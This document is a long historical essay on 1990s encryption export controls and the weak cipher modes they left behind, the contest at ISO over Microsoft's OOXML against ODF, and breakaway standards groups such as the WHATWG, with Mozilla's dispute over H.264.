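Lotus, which IBM bought in 1995, made Notes, a program that companies used for email and shared documents. Lotus's American customers had 64-bit keys, and its foreign customers wanted the same. Lotus didn't expect the law to change soon, so it negotiated. "We were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution," said Ray Ozzie, who led the program's development, in a newspaper report summarised by IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996).

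Lotus's *Differential Workfactor Cryptography* (1996) describes how the export version of Notes encrypted messages. For each message, Notes chose a random 64-bit key, encrypted 24 of its bits so that only the US government could read them, and attached those encrypted bits to the message. Anyone else who intercepted the message had to search 2⁶⁴ keys. The government could recover the 24 bits and search the remaining 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about 17 million times less work. To stop users from deleting the encrypted bits, the recipient's copy of Notes recalculated them and would not open the message if they were missing or wrong.

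Technically, this was better than the alternative. The US government could already break 40-bit keys, so it gained almost nothing, while criminals and other governments would find the encryption much harder to break. *Ozzie on Notes Crater* (Anonymous, 1996) reproduced an announcement in which Ozzie called for a "substantial rethinking" of export policy. Lotus was therefore open about conceding and continued to oppose the rule. Donn Parker, a security consultant, called the arrangement "a useful stopgap measure that has no value in the long run" in an Associated Press report forwarded by Pugh (1996) in *Crippled Notes export encryption*.

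Lotus had announced the arrangement at a conference of security specialists, but many Notes users never heard about it. In November 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Notes had 400,000 to 500,000 users in Sweden, including the 349 members of parliament and 15,000 employees of the tax agency. Metzger (1997) circulated a translation in *The Key Escrow Shoe Drops in Sweden*. The head of data security at the Swedish defence department said he hadn't known about the arrangement. The roughly 60 Swedish companies that answered a survey by an employers' group absolutely did not want to deposit keys in the United States.

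The number of users suggests that the concession didn't stop Notes from selling, but it doesn't show how many customers Lotus gained by offering 64-bit keys. The harm to Lotus's reputation is easier to see. By September 1999, a European report on American spying had cited the arrangement. That month, another engineer on a mailing list called the arrangement a "fiasco" and asked how American companies could compete when nobody trusted their software. Kaufman (1999) replied that it had never been secret and was "the best deal we could negotiate". The NSA's key was still in the product, nearly four years after Ozzie had described it as short-term.

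### Phone ciphers weakened in private

European mobile-phone engineers made similar concessions, but they did not tell the public. The digital phone standard GSM protected calls with a cipher called A5/1, or with a deliberately weaker one, A5/2, in countries that could not have A5/1. In the late 1990s engineers designed another cipher, GEA-1, to protect data sent over the same networks. The European standards institute ETSI required it to be exportable under the rules of the time. GEA-1 used a 64-bit key, and its designers kept the algorithm secret.

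These concessions helped manufacturers sell compatible phones and network equipment around the world without negotiating a separate cipher for each market. But phone companies would have bought the equipment for other reasons too, so there is no good way to estimate how much of the revenue depended on weak ciphers. Secrecy also prevented users from objecting, as the Swedes did, or adding a stronger layer of encryption themselves.

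### The engineers refuse

At a meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, in April 1995, leaders of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) asked attendees whether its standards should support export-grade security. The overwhelming consensus was that the standards should use the best security available, "regardless of national policies". Schiller (2002) recounts this decision, known in the IETF as the Danvers Doctrine, in *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols*. Schiller distinguishes between what a program must include and what people must use. A company could switch off encryption on a private network, but the program still had to include it because engineers can't predict where people will later use a protocol.

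The following year the IETF's steering group and the board that oversees the internet's architecture published a joint statement against the controls (IAB and IESG (1996)). They argued that if one country could break a system, so could others, including unfriendly countries, large corporations and some criminals. They added that messages may need to stay secret for years, during which faster computers would make weak encryption easier to break. They objected just as strongly to key escrow, in which the government or another third party holds a copy of everyone's keys. They argued that it would give thieves a new place to attack, and that criminals could defeat it by first encrypting their messages with something else.

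The IETF lost very little by refusing. It sold no software, needed no export licences and had participants in many countries. A company in Netscape's position would have lost its foreign market by taking the same position. The US government did not change course in response. In December 1998 the IAB and IESG protested again, this time against an international agreement to restrict encryption software (IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography*). Their principles lasted better than the policies they opposed. In 2015 the IETF made the 1996 statement a Best Current Practice, and the IESG wrote in its *Document Action* that the statement had "held up well".

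The Danvers Doctrine, the IETF's refusal to let governments limit the security of its standards, had a practical effect. In January 1999 the IETF published Transport Layer Security (TLS), its version of the protocol Netscape had designed to protect web traffic. By default, programs that followed the standard had to include a strong cipher, so a strong common option was ready when the export rules changed a year later. But the standard also listed export-grade ciphers as optional, so it did not set a minimum level of security.

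### Books, websites and a lawsuit

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) without asking for permission. It was a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Other people put it on American websites, foreigners downloaded it, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case without explanation. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. The government had always accepted that people could export books, and it didn't try to stop this one.

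The engineer Phil Karn had already shown how odd this was. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. The department said he could send the book anywhere but needed a licence for a floppy disk containing the same code. Karn sued, and a judge dismissed the claim in 1996.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, did better. He wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle online and argued, with the EFF's support, that requiring him to get a licence to do so violated his right to free speech. A district court agreed, and so did a panel of the federal appeals court in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government issued its new rules and asked the court to declare the case moot. Diffie and Landau write that the government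 was delighted when the court agreed, because it had feared that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls on source code.

Developers outside the United States did not need a lawsuit to distribute strong encryption. A free Australian program called SSLeay offered full-strength versions of Netscape's protocol and later grew into OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's web servers came to use. A George Washington University study, cited by New America, found that by June 1999 more than 500 companies in nearly 70 foreign countries made or distributed encryption products, which were on average about as good as American ones. In *International Cryptography* (1999), Schneier, who wrote the textbook in Karn's case, complained that officials had first denied that such products existed and then, once studies had found hundreds, dismissed them as no good. Software crosses borders far more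 easily than the AI chips whose export Anthropic wants to restrict.

### Why the rules changed

The government retreated in stages and sought something in return for most of them. In 1993 it had proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while two federal agencies kept copies of the keys. Hardly anyone wanted it. Officials then offered to relax the export rules for companies that built in "key recovery", a newer name for much the same idea.

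| Date | What companies could export | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40-bit keys | Approved methods only |
| January 1996 | 64-bit keys in Lotus Notes | The US government can read 24 bits |
| 1997 | 56-bit keys | A promise to develop key recovery |
| June 1997 | 128-bit keys in Netscape's software | For connections to certified banks |
| September 1998 | 56-bit keys | No promise of key recovery |
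| January 2000 | Keys of any length in retail products | A one-time government review |

Commerce is the most obvious explanation. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected that the controls would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The estimate was rough, but politicians could see that online shopping depended on encryption. Vice President Al Gore was also preparing to run for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. By 1999 the SAFE Act, a bill to remove most of the controls, had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, which was a majority but fewer than the 290 votes needed to override a veto if every member voted.

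Diffie and Landau think the administration changed the rules itself to avoid losing control to Congress. They write that the bill had passed five committees and was on its way to the full House, but its passage was less certain than this suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reports that two of those committees had approved much more restrictive versions. Still, the bill was waiting for a vote when the White House announced its reversal on 16 September 1999.

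The courts probably had less to do with it. Bernstein's case was about source code, which a judge could regard as speech, and even a final victory might not have let Netscape export a finished browser. The case better explains the part of the new rules that let people post free source code online if they notified the government. But open-source software was already spreading in ways that made licences almost impossible to enforce, so the government had a practical reason to relax its controls there as well.

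Foreign supply made the commercial argument much harder to answer. A government can defend a costly control if it keeps a dangerous product away from its enemies, but not if they can buy the product elsewhere. The clearest evidence came after the main change. In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on encryption exports to member countries and close partners. On 17 July the United States adopted similar rules to match its competitor, although neither American courts nor Congress had forced it to do so.

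Some of the pressure also came from the government's own advisers. In 1996 a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, recommended looser controls. Critics had expected a panel with so many former officials to side with the administration, and its report made it harder to claim that anyone who knew the secrets would support the policy. Diffie and Landau saw no immediate effect. In August 1999 a committee advising the president recommended freeing mass-market products with keys of up to 128 bits, and within weeks the White House went further. The advisers may have helped officials settle on the terms, but officials had heard similar advice for three years without taking it.

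The intelligence agencies had also become less determined. Officials had publicly defended the controls by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so their proposals increasingly suited the police, who wanted to use court orders to obtain particular suspects' keys. Key recovery did little to help the NSA, which wanted to sift foreign traffic secretly and in bulk. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which would not be secure enough until companies had a reason to build strong encryption into it.

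Commercial pressure seems to have mattered most, and it was persuasive because encryption was available from foreign suppliers, so the controls lost sales without keeping encryption from anyone. The lawsuits and the advisers affected the details of the loosening more than its date. By 1999 all four factors favored looser controls, so it isn't possible to say how long the controls would have survived if any one of them had been absent.

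### The weak modes that stayed behind

When the rules changed, companies could stop using export-grade encryption but did not have to remove it. Developers left the old modes in their programs so that the programs could still communicate with old software, and most people forgot the modes were there.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. A browser connecting to a secure website first lists the kinds of encryption it supports. An attacker who controlled part of the network could replace that list with a request for export-grade encryption. If the website still supported this, it replied with a 512-bit RSA key. (RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys described above to give the same protection.) Because of a bug, several major browsers accepted the weak key even though they had never asked for it. The attacker could then crack the key within hours and read or alter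 the traffic between the browser and the website. The flaw affected Apple and Android devices, and the NSA's website still offered the weak keys.

David Adrian and colleagues disclosed a related attack, Logjam, that May. This time the weakness was in the protocol itself. The attack worked on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret over a public channel. The method relies on a large prime number, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute.

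DROWN, an attack that Nimrod Aviram and colleagues announced in March 2016, exposed people who were using modern encryption correctly. Some servers still supported SSLv2, a protocol from 1995 with 40-bit export modes, and used the same RSA key for it as for their modern connections. An attacker could record a modern connection and decrypt it using the server's replies to specially designed SSLv2 requests, even if the visitor's browser didn't support SSLv2. The researchers did this in under eight hours, for $440 of rented computing power.

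| Attack | What was left over | Share exposed, according to researchers' scans |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 512-bit RSA keys | About 26% of secure web servers, and 37% of those with certificates that browsers trust |
| Logjam | 512-bit Diffie–Hellman | 8.4% of secure sites among the million most popular |
| DROWN | SSLv2 and its 40-bit modes | 33% of secure web servers, and 22% of those with certificates that browsers trust |

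These figures are shares of servers that an attacker could have exploited, and they don't measure how many people lost anything. Browser makers and websites fixed the problems quickly once they knew. Netscape also doesn't deserve all the blame for software that others failed to clean up for fifteen years. But nobody would have written most of these modes without the export rules and the companies' decision to build products around them. The IETF removed many obsolete options from TLS 1.3, published in 2018, and that led to a separate dispute.

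The phone ciphers failed in a similar way. In 2003 Israeli researchers showed that they could break A5/2 in less than a second. Phones used the same key for A5/2 and the stronger A5/1, so an attacker could trick a phone into briefly using the weak cipher, recover the key and decrypt calls made with the strong one. Calls could therefore be decrypted even in a country that had never accepted the export cipher, as long as its phones still supported it.

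For about two decades, people who thought about GEA-1 at all believed that its 64-bit key gave 64 bits of protection. In 2021, Christof Beierle and colleagues published an analysis showing that an attacker could break it with about as much work as a 40-bit key would require. The cipher fed its key into three registers in a way that let two of them start in only 2⁴⁰ of 2⁶⁴ possible combinations. The researchers concluded that this pattern was very unlikely to have arisen by chance, and ETSI then confirmed that the designers had limited the cipher's strength to comply with export rules. Phone makers were supposed to have dropped GEA-1 from new models after 2013, but the researchers found it in phones released as late as 2018.

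### Did conceding prolong the controls?

There is a good argument that accepting weak encryption helped prolong the export controls. The 1992 deal gave the government a rule that companies would accept, and it lasted for most of the decade. Lotus acknowledged in its own paper that the controls had succeeded by one important measure, since nobody had yet deployed strong encryption to the mass market worldwide. Special permissions may also have divided the opposition. Once banks could use 128-bit keys abroad, some of the richest customers for encryption had less reason to fight for everyone else's right to use them. The Lotus deal also showed officials that a major company would build government access into its product in order to export it, and later the same year they offered other companies a similar trade.

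But the concessions also produced much of the evidence against the policy. Students could embarrass the government by breaking 40-bit encryption because Netscape had put it on computers worldwide. Netscape could tell Congress about the German customers it was losing because it was selling in Germany. If it had refused to make a weak version, it would have had to leave the foreign market, and Thawte and Brokat would probably have grown faster. That might have proved the case against the controls sooner, but by hurting the American companies that were making that case.

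A joint refusal by the whole industry would have been much more powerful, but Lotus and Netscape could not have organised one by themselves, and any company that broke ranks would have had the export market largely to itself. Because both companies kept attacking the rule while obeying it, their concessions did little to make weak encryption respectable and probably delayed the end of the controls by months at most. They could have reduced the later damage, with much less commercial risk than by refusing, if they had removed the weak modes once the law allowed it.

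## What happened when Microsoft's document format was made a standard beside the open one?

The need for compatibility that kept export-grade encryption in use also ties people to the programs they used to write their documents. In the 2000s it made Microsoft Office very hard to replace, and a loose alliance of software companies, public officials and volunteers promoted a document format that no single company controlled. Microsoft responded by seeking official approval for its own format. Some of Microsoft's critics tried to improve that format, some campaigned against it, and some walked out of the committees that approved it.

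### Why file formats lock people in

A word-processor file is a set of instructions for rebuilding a page, and the result depends on the program that follows them. *Why ODF is the only document format compatible with digital sovereignty* (Vignoli, 2026) describes bullet points shifting and tables losing their proportions when a second program reads the instructions differently. Vignoli writes for The Document Foundation, the organisation behind the free office suite LibreOffice, and so has a side in this dispute. But if only one company knows exactly what the instructions mean, customers who switch to a competitor do risk damaging years of old files. They also have to keep exchanging new files with people who haven't switched.

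The OpenDocument Format (ODF) grew out of OpenOffice, LibreOffice's predecessor. OASIS, an industry consortium, made it a standard in 2005, and ISO's members approved it unanimously in 2006. According to Brown (2010), in the comments on *Microsoft Fails the Standards Test*, few national bodies "bothered even to glance at the text" before voting. Alex Brown, an expert on document standards, would later chair the decisive meeting on ODF's rival.

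That rival was Office Open XML (OOXML), the format of the .docx, .xlsx and .pptx files that Office has saved by default since 2007. Like ODF, it stores a document as tagged text that any programmer can open and read. But Microsoft designed it to reproduce the contents of two decades of Office files, including oddities that no other program had. The specification was several thousand pages long.

### Massachusetts asks for an open format

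In September 2005, the Massachusetts government's IT agency adopted a policy requiring ODF for office documents from January 2007. Microsoft Office couldn't save files in ODF, so the state would have to replace it or find a converter. Two months later, Microsoft announced that it would submit its own format to Ecma International, an industry standards association. A European Union committee had urged Microsoft to consider standardisation in 2004, so the Massachusetts policy wasn't the only pressure on the company, but it set a date after which Microsoft could lose a customer.

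The policy soon ran into problems within the state. Disabled employees depended on screen readers that worked well with Office but badly with its competitors. Legislators questioned the agency's authority, and Peter Quinn, the state's chief information officer, resigned, saying he had become a lightning rod. In August 2007 the state added OOXML to its list of acceptable open formats because Ecma had approved it.

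Massachusetts thus gave up most of its pressure on Microsoft a month before the first ISO ballot closed. It got a published specification for the format its employees were most likely to use, and ODF stayed on the list. But departments could now meet the policy by upgrading Office, and other governments that wanted to do the same could cite Massachusetts.

### Two ballots at ISO

Ecma submitted OOXML to ISO in December 2006 through the fast track, a procedure for specifications that an industry group has already finished. National bodies had one month to review it and five months to vote. IBM led the campaign against approval. Its motives were as commercial as Microsoft's, since its Lotus office software used ODF. Companies have no vote at ISO, so both sides lobbied the national committees.

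Some of the lobbying was crude. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee offered partner companies marketing help if they joined the committee and voted for OOXML. Microsoft disowned the offer, and the Swedish institute annulled its vote after finding that one company had voted twice. Eleven countries upgraded from observers to participating members in the two weeks before the ballot closed, according to Andy Updegrove, a lawyer whose blog LWN cited. The upgrade made their votes count towards the two-thirds majority OOXML needed.

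OOXML still failed. The first column of figures below comes from ISO's announcement, reprinted in Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007), and the second comes from ISO's *ISO/IEC DIS 29500 receives necessary votes for approval* (2008).

| | September 2007 | March 2008 | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | 53% | 75% | At least 66.7% |
| All voting countries against | 26% | 14% | At most 25% |

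The countries had sent in 3,500 comments with their votes. Several, including Norway, had voted "No with comments", meaning they might change their votes if the text changed. In February 2008 delegates met in Geneva for five days to go through the comments, and Brown chaired the meeting. Removing duplicates left just over 1,000 issues, which at eight hours a day allowed less than two and a half minutes for each. The delegates discussed the issues countries cared about most, such as accessibility and date formats, and settled the rest by voting.

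National bodies then had 30 days to change their votes, and enough did for OOXML to pass. Microsoft's *Ecma Office Open XML Document Format Appears to Win Approval* (2008) put support at 86%, while ISO put it at 75%. Both figures are right, but they count different voters. Linux Pro Magazine's *Microsoft's OOXML is an ISO Standard* reports 10 votes against among 71 countries, which leaves 61 in favour, or 86%. ISO's figure covers only participating members, of whom 24 voted yes and 8 no. If three of those 24 had voted no, OOXML would have failed again.

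Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. Mackie's *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals* (2008) reports that one disputed point was whether members had seen the final revisions before they voted. The heads of ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission, advised against taking the appeals further, on the grounds that the process had followed the rules (Updegrove, *ISO TMB Recommends Rejection of OOXML Appeals*). To proceed, an appeal needed the support of two-thirds of the members of both organisations' technical boards, and none got it. When the boards announced this in August, ISO had still not released the text of the standard to the public (Updegrove, *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals*, 2008). Two weeks later, six national members publicly questioned ISO's relevance (InternetNews, *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision*, 2008).

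The contest also disrupted work on standards unrelated to Microsoft. Techrights (2008), a site hostile to the company, quotes a report from one of ISO's document-standards working groups. According to the report, many countries had joined the parent committee only to vote on OOXML, and about two-thirds of the new members then ignored its other ballots. Since ISO counted a ballot only if half the participating members voted, several uncontroversial standards failed and had to go through another vote. The new members didn't share the committee's norm of voting even on standards that didn't interest them.

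### GNOME takes a seat

Some opponents of Microsoft thought they could use the process without supporting its result. The GNOME Foundation backs a free desktop system for Linux. One of its developers, Jody Goldberg, maintained Gnumeric, a spreadsheet program whose users needed to open Excel files. Goldberg had sat on Ecma's OOXML committee for the software company Novell. When he left the company in June 2007, GNOME joined Ecma so that he could stay on the committee.

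Goldberg raised hundreds of issues with OOXML's documentation, the last of them about charts and pivot tables, according to Waugh (2007), in *GNOME Foundation Statement on ECMA TC45-M Participation*. Developers had struggled for years with Office's older formats, and GNOME wanted to spare them the same trouble with OOXML. Jeff Waugh, a GNOME board member, told LWN that Goldberg's work had improved the documentation.

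GNOME's membership of the committee drew fierce criticism. One ODF supporter wrote that GNOME was becoming "Microsoft's cat's-paw", according to Computerworld. On GNOME's mailing list, a critic compared its membership to joining the political party you dislike most in order to improve its politics. Goldberg answered that it was more like starting a competing party and using the same law library. Richard Stallman (2007), founder of the free software movement, wasn't convinced, because by Goldberg's own account the committee was also changing the specification.

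The critics were right that others would use GNOME's name. Stallman found a web page that listed the foundation among thirteen organisations whose representatives had done the work of standardising OOXML, and he suggested asking Ecma to remove the listing. GNOME had done nothing on the committee since July. When another critic complained that Ecma was still naming GNOME, Goldberg replied that the listing was accurate because GNOME was still a member.

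By then the committee was only answering the comments from ISO's members. A contributor to the same list argued that working on those answers could only help Microsoft win approval, and that GNOME should stay out of it but keep its seat for later work. GNOME was more or less doing that already. Its own membership had given it a month or two of Goldberg's work, and it then took abuse through the autumn over the seat, which it wasn't using. Waugh doesn't separate the issues Goldberg raised for GNOME from those he had already raised for Novell, so the foundation's own contribution may have been small.

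Still, it looks like a good exchange. Clearer documentation helps anyone who writes a competing program, whether or not ISO approves the format. GNOME also said publicly that it did not endorse approval, and called Microsoft an "unreformed, convicted monopolist" in the same statement. It seems very unlikely that any country voted yes because GNOME was on a list with BP and the British Library.

Patrick Durusau, who edited the ODF standard, went further and supported approval. In open letters in early 2008, he argued that rejecting OOXML would hurt ODF, because ODF's developers needed a public definition of Office's features to translate between the formats. He got some of what he hoped for. According to Dr. Dobb's, ISO set up two groups to maintain OOXML and another to work on its compatibility with ODF. In 2011, ISO published guidelines for translating between the two formats. But the value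 of the public definition depended on whether Office followed it.

### The strict version

The most important change at the Geneva meeting was splitting OOXML into two versions. Microsoft's original included features that many countries found unacceptable, among them an obsolete drawing language. The delegates confined these features to a version called Transitional, meant for converting old documents, and left them out of the other, called Strict. Under the agreed text, new documents should not use the old features, and ISO might later remove them from the standard.

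Brown believes this division allowed OOXML to pass. Countries that had rejected the original could vote yes "in good conscience", expecting Strict to be the format of the future. Just before the final count, Chris Capossela, a senior Microsoft executive, wrote in an open letter that the company was "committed to supporting the Open XML specification that is approved by ISO/IEC". Both versions were part of that specification, so he hadn't literally promised that Office would write Strict. Three weeks after the vote, a reader asked whether a coming update would save new documents in Strict. Doug Mahugh of Microsoft (2008) replied that the company hadn't announced any such details.

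Two years later, Brown tested Capossela's promises against a preview of Office 2010. It saved new documents in Transitional, which he described as the format the world had rejected in 2007. Maintenance of the standard had also slowed. Ecma had stopped trying to improve the text, leaving that work to a handful of national experts, and some countries' error reports went unanswered while Microsoft's urgent fixes got "the red carpet treatment". Brown had defended the process against its critics, so his criticism is harder to dismiss than the same criticism from IBM would be.

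Rob Weir, who had led IBM's opposition, told Brown in the comments that he was three years too late, because Microsoft had its ISO standard and no longer had any incentive to do more. Rick Jelliffe, an Australian delegate, asked why a company that supposedly controlled the process had failed to get the standard it wanted on its first or second attempt. Jesper Lund Stocholm, a Danish delegate who shared most of Brown's concerns, thought there had never been enough time to put Strict into Office 2010.

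Stocholm's excuse no longer applied after the next release, Office 2013, which could save files in Strict, the version Microsoft was supposed to support. But users had to choose Strict from a menu, and Microsoft gave most of them no reason to. In August 2026 Vignoli wrote that Office still used Transitional by default and that the Strict option had disappeared from some versions.

The national bodies had the most influence between the two ballots, when Microsoft needed their votes. They used it to rewrite the specification, but ISO had no control over Office, so they had to take Microsoft's word about it. A second rejection would have ended the fast track, but Ecma could have resubmitted OOXML under ISO's slower ordinary rules. By the time of that vote, countries might have seen which version Office was going to write. But Microsoft might instead have given up on ISO and relied on the Ecma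 standard, which Massachusetts had already accepted, and there would then have been no Strict version.

IBM and its allies deserve some credit for that version, although they didn't want OOXML to become a standard at all. Without the defeat of September 2007, there would have been no Geneva meeting, and Microsoft would have had no reason to accept changes. The countries that voted no and listed their conditions got more out of Microsoft than those that approved the original text, though their gains were mostly on paper.

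### Norway's experts walk out

On 28 March 2008, a day before the deadline, Norway's technical committee met to decide whether to change the country's vote to yes. *OOXML Woes Continue as Norway Files Protest with ISO* (Updegrove, 2008) reports that Geir Isene, who attended, counted 19 members against the change and 5 in favour. *Norway ISO members walk out over OOXML* (iTnews, 2008) gives the count as 21 against and 2 in favour.

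The committee's chairman, Steve Pepper, told Joho the Blog that the staff of Standard Norge, the national standards body, ruled that this was not a consensus and sent most of the members out of the room. The staff then changed Norway's vote to yes, explaining that OOXML would be improved to suit users better once it was an ISO standard. Brown had lost that hope by 2010. The dissenters complained that the staff had given more weight to 37 identical letters from Microsoft's business partners than to their own experts.

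Pepper asked ISO to suspend the vote, and 19 members of the committee (Venn, Aas and colleagues, 2008) wrote to ISO asking it to record a no vote. Pepper gave up the chairmanship and led a street protest in Oslo. On 29 September, after ISO had rejected the four countries' appeals, 13 of the committee's 23 members resigned, including Pepper. One of them said that they would lose their professional credibility if they stayed.

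None of this changed the result, and correcting Norway's vote would not have changed it either. If Norway had voted against OOXML, 23 of the 32 participating members that took a side (72%) would still have supported it. The European Commission did question Standard Norge about irregularities, but EDRi's *OOXML adopted as a new standard by ISO* (2008) had reported that questioning months before the members resigned.

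The resignations can't explain why the Norwegian government adopted a policy that seems to favour the dissenters' position, because the policy was under way before the vote. According to Standardiseringsrådet, the council that advised on the government's catalogue of IT standards, the government published the catalogue's first version in December 2007, and it already allowed ODF for documents that public bodies published for further editing. The catalogue required ODF for those documents from January 2010.

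The members who resigned also lost their say in how OOXML developed. As Techrights observed, those with the strongest objections tend to leave first, and the committee becomes more compliant without them. When Brown complained that too few national experts were pressing Microsoft to fix the text, thirteen people who might have done so had already left. They might have achieved little against Microsoft, and they said they would work for better standards elsewhere. But like the EFF when it left the W3C nine years later, they resigned after losing the vote, when their departure no longer threatened anything the other side wanted.

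### Governments choose ODF, and people keep sending Word files

Norway, Britain and Germany voted for OOXML in 2008, but their governments later favoured ODF for at least some of their own documents. In July 2014 the British government chose ODF for files that officials share and edit, although Microsoft had lobbied for OOXML to be allowed as well. In Germany, the council that coordinates IT across federal and state governments decided in March 2025 that ODF should become the standard for exchanging documents by 2027, according to heise online's *Deutschland-Stack*. The council's 2026 list of standards for public administration also includes ODF (IT-Planungsrat, 2026).

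ISO approval of OOXML therefore neither obliged anyone to adopt it nor ended the use of ODF. But these policies put less pressure on Microsoft than Massachusetts did in 2005. Office has been able to read and write ODF since a 2009 update, so a department can comply without replacing Office, and its staff can keep using .docx among themselves unless somebody checks. Germany is also some way from a working system. Bundesrechnungshof (2026), the federal audit office, found that the Deutschland-Stack, the planned common platform for public services, still lacked standards its components need to work together.

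Euro-Office, an open-source suite promoted in the name of digital sovereignty, was designed to free Europe from American suppliers, but it defaults to Microsoft's formats. Vignoli (2026), in *Euro-Office and the default format*, tested the desktop version in November 2026 and found that it created new documents only as .docx, .xlsx, .pptx or PDF. Users could save a file as ODF, but they couldn't make ODF the default.

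Vignoli concedes that people receive Microsoft files every day and won't adopt a program that handles them badly. But Vignoli objects to using the format for new documents, since most users never change a default and will come to see it as normal. Nextcloud, which distributes the desktop app, offers customers another suite that concentrates on ODF, so it could presumably have chosen differently. It made much the same calculation as Mozilla did over copy protection. Vignoli would like ODF to be the default, but says that letting users and administrators choose would remove the worst of the problem.

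## When has leaving to start a rival standards group worked?

The Norwegian experts who resigned over OOXML took little with them except their expertise. In three other disputes, those who left also controlled products or networks. Browser makers abandoned the W3C's plans for HTML and eventually took control of the language. A group of technology companies built a free alternative to patented video formats, with partial success. Some banks took a weakened version of the web's encryption standard to another standards body, but few firms seem to have used it.

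### Browser makers take over HTML

In June 2004 the W3C held a workshop in San Jose on web applications, which are pages that work like programs. The W3C was then developing XHTML2, which would have been incompatible with existing web pages. Mozilla and Opera wanted to extend HTML gradually so that old pages would keep working. The participants voted against their proposal by 14 to 8, according to W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*, although O'Reilly's *HTML5* puts the vote at 11 to 8.

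Ian Hickson, then at Opera, wrote that every browser maker present favoured some version of the proposal, but that the other members easily outnumbered them. Many participants thought the browser was finished, yet Hickson noticed the same people complaining that Mozilla, Opera and Safari were holding back the W3C's newer formats by not supporting them.

Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera had set up the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). Its founding statement promised specifications that mass-market browsers, in particular Safari, Mozilla and Opera, would implement. According to Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (2019), the W3C agreed in October 2006 to work with the new group on HTML, the W3C closed its XHTML2 group in 2009, and the two organisations began editing separate versions of HTML in 2012.

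The final dispute came in 2018, over the Document Object Model (DOM), which defines how a program can read and change a web page. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, by then the WHATWG's four members, all opposed the W3C's plan to approve its own new version. The W3C had hundreds of other members, but the plan did not go ahead, according to *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*. In May 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing its own versions of HTML and the DOM and to endorse periodic snapshots of the WHATWG's texts instead. In 2021 the two groups extended the arrangement to other specifications.

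The founders won without having most of the users. In 2004 the great majority of people browsed with Microsoft's Internet Explorer. But the W3C needed browser makers to carry out its plan, and they didn't build XHTML2, so website owners had no reason to write pages in it that no browser could display. The founders' plan was much easier to adopt because it added to what already worked. Brendan Eich of Mozilla wanted to supply extra code that would make the new features work in Internet Explorer too, so website owners could use them without losing most of their visitors.

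The founders also kept their seats at the W3C when they left one of its projects, so they could still negotiate with the organisation and object to its later drafts. The W3C was useful to them because its process gets companies to commit their patents. Talks on the 2019 agreement began after the WHATWG adopted a patent policy and some of the W3C's working methods. Under the agreement, the W3C can take a lasting disagreement to the WHATWG's steering group, and the W3C's director helps resolve it.

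The result is better for the web than two conflicting versions of HTML, but it leaves less power to organisations that don't make browsers. The W3C promised to keep pressing for accessibility and privacy in the WHATWG's work. One reader of the announcement called the agreement subjugation. Because browser makers could ignore the W3C, they had spared the web an impractical standard, but they had also been able to adopt copy protection without waiting for the W3C's approval.

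### Mozilla refuses a video format, then accepts it

Mozilla also spent years refusing to support H.264, the most widely used format for online video. A body called MPEG LA collected royalties for the format's patent holders from, among others, companies that shipped products containing H.264 or charged people to watch H.264 video. Building the format into Firefox would have cost Mozilla $5 million in fees, according to *Mozilla reconsiders its stance on H.264 video codec*.

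Besides requiring a fee, patent licensing conflicted with free software licences, which let anyone copy a program, change it and pass it on. If Mozilla had bought a patent licence, it would have covered Mozilla's own copies of Firefox but not modified versions that volunteers distributed. Volunteers who give a program away have no sales from which to pay royalties, and often can't count the copies. Other people could no longer have safely used all of Firefox's code, even though it would still have been open.

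Mozilla therefore supported free formats, including Google's WebM. Its refusal to support H.264 depended heavily on Google, which promised to remove H.264 from Chrome but never did. On desktop computers, websites could use the Flash plug-in to play H.264 video in Firefox, so the refusal put little pressure on them to switch formats. On phones, where Flash was disappearing, Firefox users couldn't watch H.264 video.

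In March 2012, Mozilla's director of research proposed using the H.264 decoders that manufacturers had already licensed and installed on phones (Gal, 2012). Eich supported the change in *Video, Mobile, and the Open Web* (2012). Streaming Media's *Mozilla Browser to Support H.264 Video Codec* reprints Mozilla's explanation that WebM had needed a bigger backer a year earlier. Holding out alone, it said, would "kill our mobile initiatives in order to appear pure". H.264 reached the test version of Firefox for Android that October (Eich, *HTML5 Video Update*, 2012), and Mozilla was working on desktop support.

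A year later Cisco, which makes networking and video-calling equipment, offered a free H.264 module. Cisco would pay the royalties, but only for copies downloaded from Cisco. Anyone could read and change the module's code, but anyone who distributed their own version would need a patent licence. Eich welcomed the module in *Cisco's H.264 Good News* (2013) because it would let Firefox exchange video with other browsers and systems. This solved Mozilla's problem, but patents remained a problem for other free software. Mozilla made a similar bargain over copy protection seven months later.

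The module also made it easier to settle a long argument at the IETF. Engineers writing the standards for WebRTC, which lets people make video calls in a browser without a plug-in, disagreed about which video format every browser should have to support. Some wanted H.264, which phones and conferencing equipment already used. Others wanted VP8, the royalty-free format inside WebM, although its opponents doubted that it was free of other companies' patents. In November 2014 they agreed that browsers must support both.

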